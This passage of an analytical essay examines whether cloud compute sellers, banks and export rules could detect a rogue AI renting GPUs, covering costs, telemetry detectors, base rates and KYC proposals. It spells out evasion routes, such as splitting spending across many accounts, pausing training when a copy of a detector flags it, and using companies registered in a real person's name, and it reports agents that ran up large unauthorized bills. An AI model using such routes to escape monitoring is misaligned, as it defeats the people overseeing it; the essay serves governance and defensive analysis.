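The calculations so far assume that a capable AI needs 1 trillion parameters, but the model size needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly. By the memory rule, a 30-billion-parameter model needs only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it fits easily on a single H100, which costs $2,160 a month. If such a model could do what a trillion-parameter model does now, the cost of keeping the AI running would fall by seven-eighths.

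Capable models are also becoming easier to obtain. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A rogue AI could therefore give routine work to a small open model and run a copy of itself, which would cost more, only for the hard parts.

However, the AI might not be able to replace itself with the smaller model. If its aims result from its own training, another developer's model would not share them, and the AI would first have to train that model to act as it wanted. Storing its own parameters at lower precision would avoid this problem, but it would save less money and, if the precision were too low, make the model worse.

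The price of using language models is falling even faster than their size. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running them at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At the slowest rate, the cost of running our example would fall from $17,280 a month to $1,920 a month after a year. But a lower price per answer does not always make the server cheaper. A company that serves thousands of customers can spread the cost of a machine across all of them, whereas an AI that runs a private copy pays for the whole machine even when it is mostly idle.

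Part of the saving comes from better chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, can now produce 30 times as much text per second on frontier workloads as the H100's generation did a year earlier. A B200 costs about twice as much to rent as an H100, so if the comparison holds chip for chip, each unit of text costs about one-fifteenth as much. This saving is probably near the upper end of what a user could expect. In a broader comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while the raw computing capacity of its chips grew 2.6 times, so the same raw computing power can do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

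Newer chips also have more memory. According to AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, a single machine with eight of its MI355X chips can hold Kimi K3, which needs four servers of H100s. A seller would see one rented machine instead of four, although the newer machine would cost more per hour.

These savings lower the cost of a *fixed* level of ability. They help less if a rogue AI has to compete with the newest systems, for instance because banks and software companies use those systems to find intruders. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so staying at the frontier has become more expensive. Efficiency gains therefore weaken premise 2 more for an AI that wants to survive unnoticed than for one that tries to keep up with the leading AI companies.

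### Consumer GPUs and owned machines

The memory rule assumes the whole model is in GPU memory. Hobbyists avoid this by keeping most of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper and slower. A guide from CraftRigs, a site for people who build their own AI computers, describes how to run the 1.04-trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 on a computer with one 24 GB GPU and 256 GB of ordinary memory. To make the model fit, the user compresses it to 1.8 bits per parameter, which reduces the file to 240 GB.

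The result is a slow model that writes 7–10 tokens a second (a token is a short word or part of one). Running nonstop, it could produce 600,000 to 860,000 tokens a day. That might be enough for writing messages or planning, but the slow speed would seriously handicap an AI that had to read large amounts of text or react quickly. Compression this heavy is also likely to cause more mistakes.

Consumer GPUs are also cheap to rent. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that one Chinese platform charged 1.92 yuan (about $0.27) an hour for an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. That is just under $200 a month. At this scale, running an AI could cost less than carrying out many terrorist plots, and premise 2 fails completely.

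Buying the machines would remove most of the monthly bill. GMI Cloud puts the price of an eight-GPU H100 server at $200,000–320,000. Renting one at $24 an hour would cost that much after 12 to 18 months, ignoring what an owner would pay for electricity and space. SMM reports a quote in China of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, which equals 40 months' rent at the highest local rate, but cautions that one quote does not establish a market price.

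A server costs little to run compared with its purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, or about 2.4% of the initial cost. At the same ratio, a $200,000–320,000 server would cost roughly $5,000–8,000 a year to run. A small owner would probably pay more, because a single server has none of a large site's economies of scale, but still far less than the $210,000 a year it costs to rent the same machine.

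Nearly all the spending on an owned server happens at once, so the sale is the best chance to notice the buyer, as it was with Aldawsari's order for phenol. GMI Cloud puts the wait for delivery at 6–12 months, which gives the seller plenty of time to ask who the buyer is, if the seller has a reason to.

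## Whether such spending stands out from ordinary customers

The third premise is that a rogue AI's spending stands out from that of legitimate customers. It could stand out because the customer pays an unusual firm, spends an unusual amount, or uses the machines in an unusual way. Payment records show the payee and the amount, but only the seller's usage records give evidence of how the machines were used.

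A payment is most useful as a warning sign when few people have an innocent reason to pay the recipient. A bank can roughly infer what a customer bought from a payment to a neocloud, but many lawful companies buy the same thing. The payment is more informative when it doesn't fit the payer's business. For example, a bank might reasonably ask why a dental practice had begun spending $17,000 a month on GPUs. But an AI that could choose its cover would probably pose as a software company, which could easily explain the purchase.

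### Large and sudden bills

Businesses spent $143 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high*. A rogue AI with a fleet of 750 H100s would spend about $4.9 million a quarter, or about one dollar in every 29,000 of that total. Cloud spending includes much besides GPUs, so this ratio understates the fleet's share of GPU rental. If GPU rental were a tenth of the market, the fleet would account for about one dollar in every 2,900 spent on it.

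Sellers look at individual accounts, and at $1.62 million a month the fleet would be a substantial customer for almost any of them. Heim and colleagues expect any one seller to have only a few customers with enough hardware for frontier training, so its staff could examine each one. A customer using only one or two servers would not attract this attention.

Rapid growth is not a reliable sign either. Lightwave's *Cloud infrastructure services spending rose over $7.5B in Q3* (2025) reports that GPU rental revenue was growing by more than 200% a year. An account whose GPU bill triples in a year is therefore growing no faster than the market.

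Software also runs up sudden bills without any rogue AI behind them. In May 2026, an AI agent spent $6,531.30 on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in about a day, according to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by the network engineer Lan Tian. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members mostly run small servers. The agent's operator gave it full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning the network, according to InfoQ (2026). The agent set up five large servers and other equipment, then repeatedly reran its set-up template, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

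Logan Kelly cautions on the blog of the software company Waxell that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. If the figure is right, the agent spent about eleven times as much in a day as a rogue AI would spend on an eight-GPU server.

An accounting agent at an unnamed financial company ran up a larger bill. Churchill (2026) relays the case in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, drawing on press coverage of a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. The agent found a corrupted ledger entry, and the tool it used to reformat the entry failed. It kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid calls to online services in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, close to the $54,000 it would cost to rent 750 H100s for a day.

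Thieves cause similar jumps in spending. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a three-person company in Mexico whose monthly bill grew about 455-fold in two days after someone apparently stole the code that let software charge its account. Spending limits do not always stop this. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who also got past a $1,400 cap.

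A rule that flagged every sudden increase in spending would catch all of these customers, but it might miss a rogue AI that rented one server and paid the same $17,280 every month. The operator of the DN42 agent found out about its spending because the charge appeared on the operator's own card. If an AI paid its own bills, no cardholder would complain, so the seller would have to notice the problem itself.

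### What the usage record reveals

Heim and colleagues used privacy policies and interviews with large and small firms to examine what compute sellers know about their customers. Sellers already collect much of the technical data, and customers cannot easily falsify all of it.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do sellers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, device, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
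| Billing data | Type of machine, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Chip data | How busy each GPU and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably with a loss of speed |
| Contents | Code, training data, model settings | No | Sellers normally cannot look |

Billing data alone put a ceiling on how much computing a customer has done:

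maximum operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of use

Eight H100s running for 30 days can perform at most about 2 × 10²² operations. The largest known training run took about 24,000 times as many, so the seller can be certain that this customer has not trained a frontier model. If the customer is running a model, the seller can use the same total to estimate roughly how many copies are running, or how fast.

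Load data can distinguish training a model from running one because large training runs keep thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside. Training also uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text. In both cases the chips process the text, but in training they also work out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text, and then update the parameters.

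*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise AI training without seeing the customer's code, data or model. The program used nine standard readings, such as power draw and temperature, that Nvidia chips report once a second. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The program recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly classified 3.06% of other work as training.

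The researchers also posed as a customer trying to avoid detection. In one disguise, the customer ran a copy of the detection program and paused training whenever the copy flagged its activity as suspicious. Such tricks evaded an earlier version of the program up to 94% of the time. After training on similar tricks, the program caught 43–87% of those it had not seen before. A capable AI could use the same methods, although pausing its own training would slow it down.

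These readings are useful only if the customer cannot forge them. A seller that controls the underlying machine can partly protect them, but a customer who owns the server could report anything. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on the customer's reports by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Their program used five seconds of readings to distinguish between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

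Researchers tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. A program trained on the other disguises caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates to the model with long stretches of ordinary running, in 48–88% of cases. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised that rate to at least 98%.

A probe of this kind might help a data centre that houses a customer's own servers, but it would need access to the inside of each server. An ordinary electricity meter would be too slow. The researchers took 10 million readings a second and found that the method worked nearly as well with about 39,000 a second.

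All this work concerns whether a customer is training a model, but a rogue AI would spend most of its time running one, as many lawful customers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as governance of training, because legal thresholds such as those in the EU's AI Act depend on the computing power used to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and running may come to look more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart.

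A seller cannot tell from usage records what a customer is using the computing power for. Heim and colleagues conclude that a seller cannot currently check details such as which model a customer is running without seeing the customer's code or data. Sellers do not normally look at either unless the customer agrees, the law compels them, or they need to keep their systems working. Heim and colleagues hope sellers could shut down an AI that behaves like a computer worm, but they judge that a seller could not recognise one without looking at the code or data. The seller could still close the whole account if someone else identified the customer.

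Secure areas built into some newer chips might eventually let customers prove which model they are running without revealing anything else. A seller could then check the model against a list of stolen ones. An AI that can alter its own parameters might evade a simple check.

Sellers find it just as hard to tell whether a person or an AI is in control. The DN42 agent set up its servers with a template, as engineers routinely do. A load that stays level through the night might help a seller distinguish a rogue AI from a chatbot service, whose users mostly sleep at the same time, but not from companies that run large jobs overnight or the many that now have their own agents working around the clock.

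### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose that rogue AIs or other illicit users control 10 of a seller's 100,000 accounts, and that a rule flags 90% of the illicit accounts and 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 9 illicit accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones. This hypothetical rule is probably better than anything a seller could build today.

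The rule flags 9 of the 10 illicit accounts. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000 legitimate customers, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts is correct.

A second check that is as accurate as the first and independent of it would keep 90% of the 9 true alerts and 1% of the 1,000 false ones. That would leave about 8 illicit accounts and 10 legitimate ones, few enough to investigate thoroughly.

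| Checks | Illicit accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| Two checks, the second repeating 20% of the first's false alarms | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Two checks that always agree | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Independence means that a legitimate customer who fails the first check is no more likely than any other to fail the second. That seems doubtful, because a new company with a fast-growing bill, few staff and heavily automated accounts might fail both a payment check and a usage check for the same reason. If one in five of the wrongly flagged customers also fails the second check, as in the table's third row, investigators have 200 innocent customers to clear instead of 10.

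The best second check would draw on a different kind of evidence. Aldawsari's false answers to his supplier strengthened the doubt that his delivery address had raised. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar check for sellers of compute, who could ask large customers what they intend to run, compare the answer with the usage data, and follow up when the two don't match. This would expose a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot while training a new model, but not an AI that truthfully said it was running a model and lied only about why.

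A thousand false alarms might still be manageable for a large seller, since reviewing them at two hours each would take one person about a year. But the reviewer would have to pick out 9 real cases from records that do not show the customer's purpose. The rule also might not catch 90% of real cases in practice, because nobody has a collection of known rogue AI accounts to test it on.

Rahman and Tajdari's detection program illustrates the base-rate problem. When it identified training, it was right about 97% of the time, but 867 of the 1,404 runs in the study were training. Among 100,000 accounts, almost none of them training, its false-positive rate of 3.06% would produce about 3,000 false alarms. The program's sensitivity is adjustable, and the researchers expect that a compute seller would choose a less sensitive setting to avoid flagging legitimate customers. The seller would then also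 miss more training.

### Splitting the spending

Suppose sellers had to report every customer who spent more than $50,000 a month (also an invented figure). One customer renting 750 H100s would be far above that threshold. But the 93 copies of the AI that fit on those GPUs at 4-bit precision do not need to share an account. Each could rent its own eight-GPU server for $17,280 a month, well below the threshold, and exchange messages with the others over the ordinary internet.

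Training is harder to divide because the chips have to combine their results as they work. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would need more than ten sellers, each with a great many chips, to keep a next-generation training run below a suitable threshold. Newer methods weaken this argument by reducing how often the chips must communicate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An AI would not face this difficulty if it were only running more copies of itself.

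Egan and Heim would make sellers responsible for spotting one customer who poses as several, and they think sellers' existing fraud controls probably do some of this already. A shared payment card or internet address might connect the accounts. To connect accounts held with different sellers, they propose a way for the sellers to share information.

Splitting the spending across accounts also carries a risk for the AI, since every new account is another chance to make a mistake. If each of 93 accounts had an independent 5% chance of arousing suspicion, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95⁹³, or about 99%. However, an AI would probably set up all the accounts in much the same way, so they might all avoid suspicion. If one account were caught, the AI would also lose only one server, unless investigators could trace the other 92 accounts from it.

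### Payment monitoring for export-controlled goods

The closest system governments have tried is payment monitoring for goods under export controls. Many of these goods, such as electronic components, have both civilian and military uses, so the payment looks ordinary and the danger depends on who finally receives the goods. On June 28, 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FinCEN and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a joint alert urging banks to watch for attempts to evade the controls. They issued a second alert on May 19, 2023. Banks that filed suspicious activity reports in response included a standard phrase, which let analysts find the reports.

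FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data*, published on September 8, 2023, analyses the 333 reports received between the first alert and July 12, 2023. Banks filed 96% of them. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, or about $3 million each on average, although the total includes attempted payments and updates to earlier reports. Most of the companies FinCEN analysed had links to the electronics industry, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases BSA analysis on suspected Russia-related activity* (2023).

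The banks usually could not see which product a customer had bought. They worked out the customer's line of business from know-your-customer (KYC) records, public sources and sometimes invoices, then looked for payments that made little sense. One US company that made parts for moving fluids received money from Russia until October 2022, when payments began coming from a company in Central Asia instead. The change suggested that a Russian buyer might be using an intermediary.

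According to FinCEN, the reports led to new investigations and helped existing ones, and officials detained or seized some shipments. This is good evidence that payments can reveal a purchase even when the bank cannot see the product. But FinCEN does not say how many reports proved correct, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Some of the transactions dated back as far as 2016, so part of the monitoring was a review of past payments.

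The banks had clues they would lack in a search for a rogue AI. They knew which country the goods must not reach, had a government list of restricted companies, and could compare payments before and after the invasion. A rogue AI has no home country, and its company would not be on any list.

A similar alert about compute would need other signs. One might be a business account used to pay large cloud bills but no wages, rent or taxes. A bank could notice this more easily than a compute seller, because the bank sees the customer's other payments. But the account of a one-person software company run from home that has not yet made a profit could look much the same.

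## Whether compute sellers are a narrower checkpoint than banks

Premise 4 is that a rogue AI's spending passes through few sellers, who can see and refuse it. This is clearly true of the companies that design AI chips, but an AI would normally rent from a cloud company or a marketplace instead, and there are many more of those. How narrow the checkpoint is depends on how many GPUs the AI wants and how small a seller it can get them from.

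### How many sellers there are at each level

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. AMD and a few large technology companies, such as Google and Amazon, design most of the rest. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines, which they sell to cloud companies, distributors and other businesses. The number of sellers grows at almost every step towards the final customer.

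The numbers in this table are rough orders of magnitude, because the United States keeps no register of compute sellers like the ones it keeps of banks.

| Level | Sellers | What a small buyer can get |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers | A handful | Very little directly |
| Server makers and distributors | Dozens or more | A whole server, often after a long wait |
| Large clouds | About ten worldwide | Machines by the hour or on contract |
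| Neoclouds | Dozens at least | Machines by the hour or on contract |
| Marketplaces | Dozens of platforms, with many more machine owners behind them | Single GPUs by the hour |
| Owners of second-hand GPUs | Unknown | One or a few machines, sometimes for cash |

Researchers have had more success counting data centres. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. Most belong to large US technology companies. Only a minority contain AI chips, and when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, nobody knew exactly how many. The estimate also leaves out smaller sites that would be big enough for a rogue AI. An eight-GPU H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 750 GPUs need only about 1 megawatt, plus cooling.

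A few large companies dominate cloud computing, so they could close most of the market to a rogue AI, but the AI would need very little of it. Suppose again that GPU rental makes up a tenth of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If sellers with 99% of the rental business turned rogue AIs away, the remaining 1% would be worth $143 million a quarter. At $3 an hour, that pays for about 22,000 H100s, or 29 fleets of 750. Lawful customers would already be using most of those chips, but an AI that needed only eight could probably outbid one of those customers.

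The same 22,000 GPUs would be far too few for the largest known training run, which would need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. A checkpoint that covers most of the market could therefore prevent a rogue AI from training a frontier model and might slow the growth of a fleet of copies, but it would do little to stop a few copies from surviving.

### The GPUs that nobody tracks

In online debates about whether AI systems could replicate on their own, people often object to relying on compute sellers because many GPUs are already untracked. Companies resell their old servers, gamers own powerful graphics cards, and some small hosts ask for little more than an email address and a payment. An AI that a large cloud company turned away could try these sources next.

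Even if this objection is right, most of the supply could still be closed to rogue AIs. The newest chips are mostly in large data centres, whose owners are easy to find. Untracked GPUs tend to be older, and an AI that wanted hundreds of them would have to deal with many owners, who would have different equipment and ask different questions. The machines might also be too far apart to be used together for training. Whether the untracked supply matters therefore depends on how much harm an AI could do with a few dozen GPUs.

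Experience with US export controls suggests that determined buyers move to another level of the market. After the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of the largest importers of US chips (National Law Review, 2026). Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on the same chips in data centres in nearby countries. There were also signs that some chips were reaching China.

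Those companies had lawyers, offices and large budgets, and many of them believed that renting was legal. A rogue AI would have fewer advantages. Still, the controls applied to one of the most concentrated levels of the market, and the buyers got around them by going to a different kind of seller.

### Compared with the banking system

At the end of 2024, the United States had about 4,500 federally insured banks and a similar number of credit unions. In fiscal year 2023, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from banks and other firms. The 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, including money for 350 staff, according to Egan and Heim. That is about 13,000 reports a year per staff member, although police and other agencies also search the reports.

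By comparison, few firms could rent out 750 H100s at short notice. An official could phone all of them in a week or two. An agency that received reports only about customers renting that many would also have far fewer reports to read than FinCEN does.

Compute sellers, however, lack the system that banks have for finding and reporting suspicious customers. A bank needs a licence, government examiners inspect it, and it files its reports on a standard form. The Egmont Group connects the financial intelligence units of 166 jurisdictions, so investigators can ask for help when money crosses a border. No comparable organisation exists for compute. The banking system is expensive to run. Egan and Heim give an estimate of $40.7 billion for what US financial institutions spent on complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

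The history of bank reporting also suggests that rules for compute sellers would not be enough without enforcement. Regulators barely enforced the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports from other banks then rose sharply, and customers began trying harder to avoid being reported. If compute sellers followed the same course, a law might exist for years before it changed what they did.

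Compute sellers are therefore a narrower checkpoint than banks for anyone who wants hundreds of GPUs, but a less well guarded one. It is unclear whether they are narrower for a buyer who wants a single server.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

In their 2023 paper, Egan and Heim argued that the US government should require compute sellers, mostly cloud companies, to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks on their largest customers. They left open the possibility of also covering hardware sellers and technology companies that use their own chips.

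The checks would begin when a customer's total use of compute approached a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold equal to the amount that developers had used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A seller can calculate the customer's total from the chip-hours it already records for billing. It could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end the customer's access if the checks were still incomplete when the total reached the threshold.

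The seller would verify the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was renting it to. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that did not fit the stated purpose. If a customer matched a high-risk profile, the seller would report the customer to a new unit in the US Department of Commerce, which could order the seller to pause or end the service.

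Most of Egan and Heim's examples of high risk concern sanctioned companies and links to particular countries, but one, an unclear source of funding, would fit a rogue AI well. The seller could ask such a customer to explain its funding and cut it off if it gave no explanation. An AI funded by stolen money or anonymous donations might find that question harder to answer than one about its registered address.

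Egan and Heim preferred controlling rented compute to controlling chip sales because a seller can end a customer's access at any time. Once a government allows a chip to be exported, it cannot get the chip back or control what the new owner does with it. A customer who rents the chip can use it by the hour but doesn't own it, and the seller can see how much they use.

The scheme would place little burden on the industry. Egan and Heim expected it to apply to only a handful of models at first. Orders large enough to be covered cost tens of millions of dollars and usually require negotiating with a sales team, so the sellers would already know about them. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

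That expectation is reasonable for AI developers, but a rogue AI that was only running copies of itself would stay below the threshold for a long time. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to outside estimates. Eight H100s running nonstop at full speed would take about 80 years to perform that many, and 750 would take about ten months. Both would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

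Egan and Heim also mentioned a "tiered" scheme, which could apply light identity checks to every cloud account and reserve the full investigation for the largest. The light checks would be more useful for finding a rogue AI on one or two servers because they would reach smaller customers, but the AI might need only a name and a working payment card to pass them.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

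The US government had already taken a step towards checks on every account. In January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify and record who was opening accounts. The order was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who used US cloud services to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

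The Commerce Department proposed rules under both orders in January 2024. The rules would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and the people who owned or controlled them, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Because a seller cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking, it would in practice have had to ask every customer some questions.

The proposed identity checks had no minimum size, so they could have applied to an AI renting a single server. But they would have left a gap, because an AI using a real American's name would have counted as a domestic customer. The separate reports on AI training would not have covered an AI that was running without doing any training.

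The department had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. That month, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had been the main legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks rested on Trump's 2021 order, which a later administration could still use.

### The rule of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 the United States released a rule on rented compute that works through export controls and does not impose a general duty to identify customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued the rule. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on American technology. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud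 Computing* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it is already binding while BIS collects comments. The comment period runs to January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule covers advanced chips, and servers containing them, supplied to data centres outside the United States. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a certain amount of compute to companies from listed countries. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

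**The threshold.** BIS measures compute in total processing performance (TPP), which describes how fast a chip is and takes no account of how long anyone uses it:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The rule's threshold is 12 million, so a data centre crosses it with 758 H100s. Renting that many at $3 an hour each costs about $1.64 million a month. With Nvidia's newer chips, it takes 334 B200s or 223 B300s to reach the threshold, according to National Law Review. Unless BIS raises the threshold, the number of chips needed to reach it will keep falling as chips get faster.

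An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together sites that work as a single pool. Sites can count as a pool if, for instance, they share workloads or copy data between them, even if their only link is digital. The rule would probably not cover an AI that rented small amounts of computing power from forty unrelated sellers, because those sellers would not be pooling their machines.

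A chip supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. The supplier may also have to ask whom those customers serve. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre customer from an unlisted country that trains AI models for a company from a listed one, or provides models to it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" could trigger the licence requirement even in an allied country.

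If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under export law already includes being aware that something is highly probable. The presumption goes further by making ignorance risky for the supplier. A data centre that does not know who its customers are may therefore have trouble buying more chips.

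The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing that much compute to a company from a listed country, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, and the operator can be liable even if it did not import the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

Parts of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access but has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part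 of the rule.

### Why the rule would miss most rogue AIs

Suppose a rogue AI persuades someone to register a company in Ireland and rents 800 H100s in an Irish data centre. The bill is about $1.7 million a month, and the chips exceed the threshold. When the data centre next orders chips, the supplier asks whether any of its customers belong to owners in a listed country, and the data centre truthfully says no. Everyone has complied with the rule without asking who decides what the GPUs do.

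The AI would be even less likely to be noticed if it rented only one server. It could also rent in the United States, where the rule does not apply because chips in an American data centre have not been exported.

| | Egan and Heim's scheme | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal by researchers | Not final by January 2025 | In force |
| Main concern | Developers of frontier models | Foreign hackers and foreign AI training | Companies tied to listed countries |
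| Smallest customer covered | One using about as much compute as GPT-4's training | Any foreign account | More than 12 million TPP in total |
| Data centres in the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rogue AI on one server | Missed | Identity check if foreign | Missed |
| Rogue AI on 800 H100s | Missed for at least nine months | Identity check if foreign | Missed unless tied to a listed country |

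The rule could still help indirectly. A data centre has to know which of its customers have ties to listed countries to work out how much compute they receive. The rule's wording on ownership checks refers to *any* customers, so a cautious operator outside the United States might ask even small customers who owns them. The answers could expose a company with no identifiable owner, but they would not expose an AI whose company is registered in a real person's name.

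Another part of the rule may reduce the number of untracked GPUs. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company or has a US parent. In that case, they must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties, product, quantity and destination. If BIS required similar reports for more countries, it would know more about who owns large numbers of chips, though not about who rents them.

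BIS has used chip licences to impose customer checks before. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allows certain chips to go to China and Macau only if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. A government that wanted to find rogue AIs could attach a similar condition to many more sales, for example by requiring every data centre that receives advanced chips to confirm that a person is responsible for each customer using more than 8 or 16 GPUs. A few chip designers and server makers would then make a much larger number of compute sellers check their customers, which is probably the best way to use the concentration at the top of the market.

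### The privacy objection

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, has objected to customer reporting, citing the Stored Communications Act. This 1986 law limits what companies that store or process data for the public may tell the government about their customers. They generally cannot volunteer even basic account records unless the customer agrees or another exception applies. Investigators normally need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, depending on what they want.

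A duty to report suspicious customers would reverse that arrangement. Sellers would send information to the government without an investigator first having to justify a request about a particular person. Congress has accepted this for banks, but cloud companies hold much more than payment records. Their customers include newspapers, medical services, churches and political campaigns, and some people would have good reason to worry about a file linking their names to their computing. A Commerce Department rule could not override the Act, so a general reporting scheme would probably need new legislation.

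Supporters of customer checks can reply that a high threshold would exempt almost everyone, since very few newspapers or churches rent as many as 750 GPUs. Sellers could also rely on billing records without opening customers' files, as Egan and Heim propose. They reject a threshold low enough to cover every AI model because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

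This reply is a good defence of a scheme to find frontier developers, but it is less convincing for rogue AIs, because the high threshold that protects privacy also excludes an AI running on a few servers. Lowering the threshold to eight GPUs would cover many start-ups and university laboratories, nearly all of them innocent.

A compromise would be to separate checking customers from reporting them. Sellers could verify the identity of everyone who rented more than a few GPUs and keep the records themselves. They would report a customer only above a high threshold or when they had specific grounds for suspicion, and investigators could get the other records through a court. The government could then quickly find out who was behind an account when it had a reason to ask, without receiving a list of everyone who rents GPUs.

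Sellers that want to compare customer lists face a further legal problem, because US antitrust law restricts what competitors may share. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said, however, that properly designed exchanges about cybersecurity threats are unlikely to raise concerns. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both of their lists without revealing the others. Two sellers could use it to discover that they shared a customer, but only if the customer had given both of them the same name, card number or other detail.

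### What a seller can do that a bank cannot

A compute seller has usage records, so it can compare what a customer says with what the machines are doing. It can also ask questions when a customer requests more machines. A customer who wants to go from 8 GPUs to 80 has a reason to answer, and the seller can refuse the extra machines without interrupting the ones already running. For a doubtful account, this may be better than an immediate shutdown, because a legitimate customer, such as a hospital with a badly labelled project, would not lose any work.

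Sellers may first have to change their contracts. Katten advises data centres affected by the November 2026 rule to reserve the right to audit customers and to suspend or end their service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers and operators the information they need. A seller that signed a three-year agreement without those rights could face a claim for damages if it acted on a suspicion that proved wrong.

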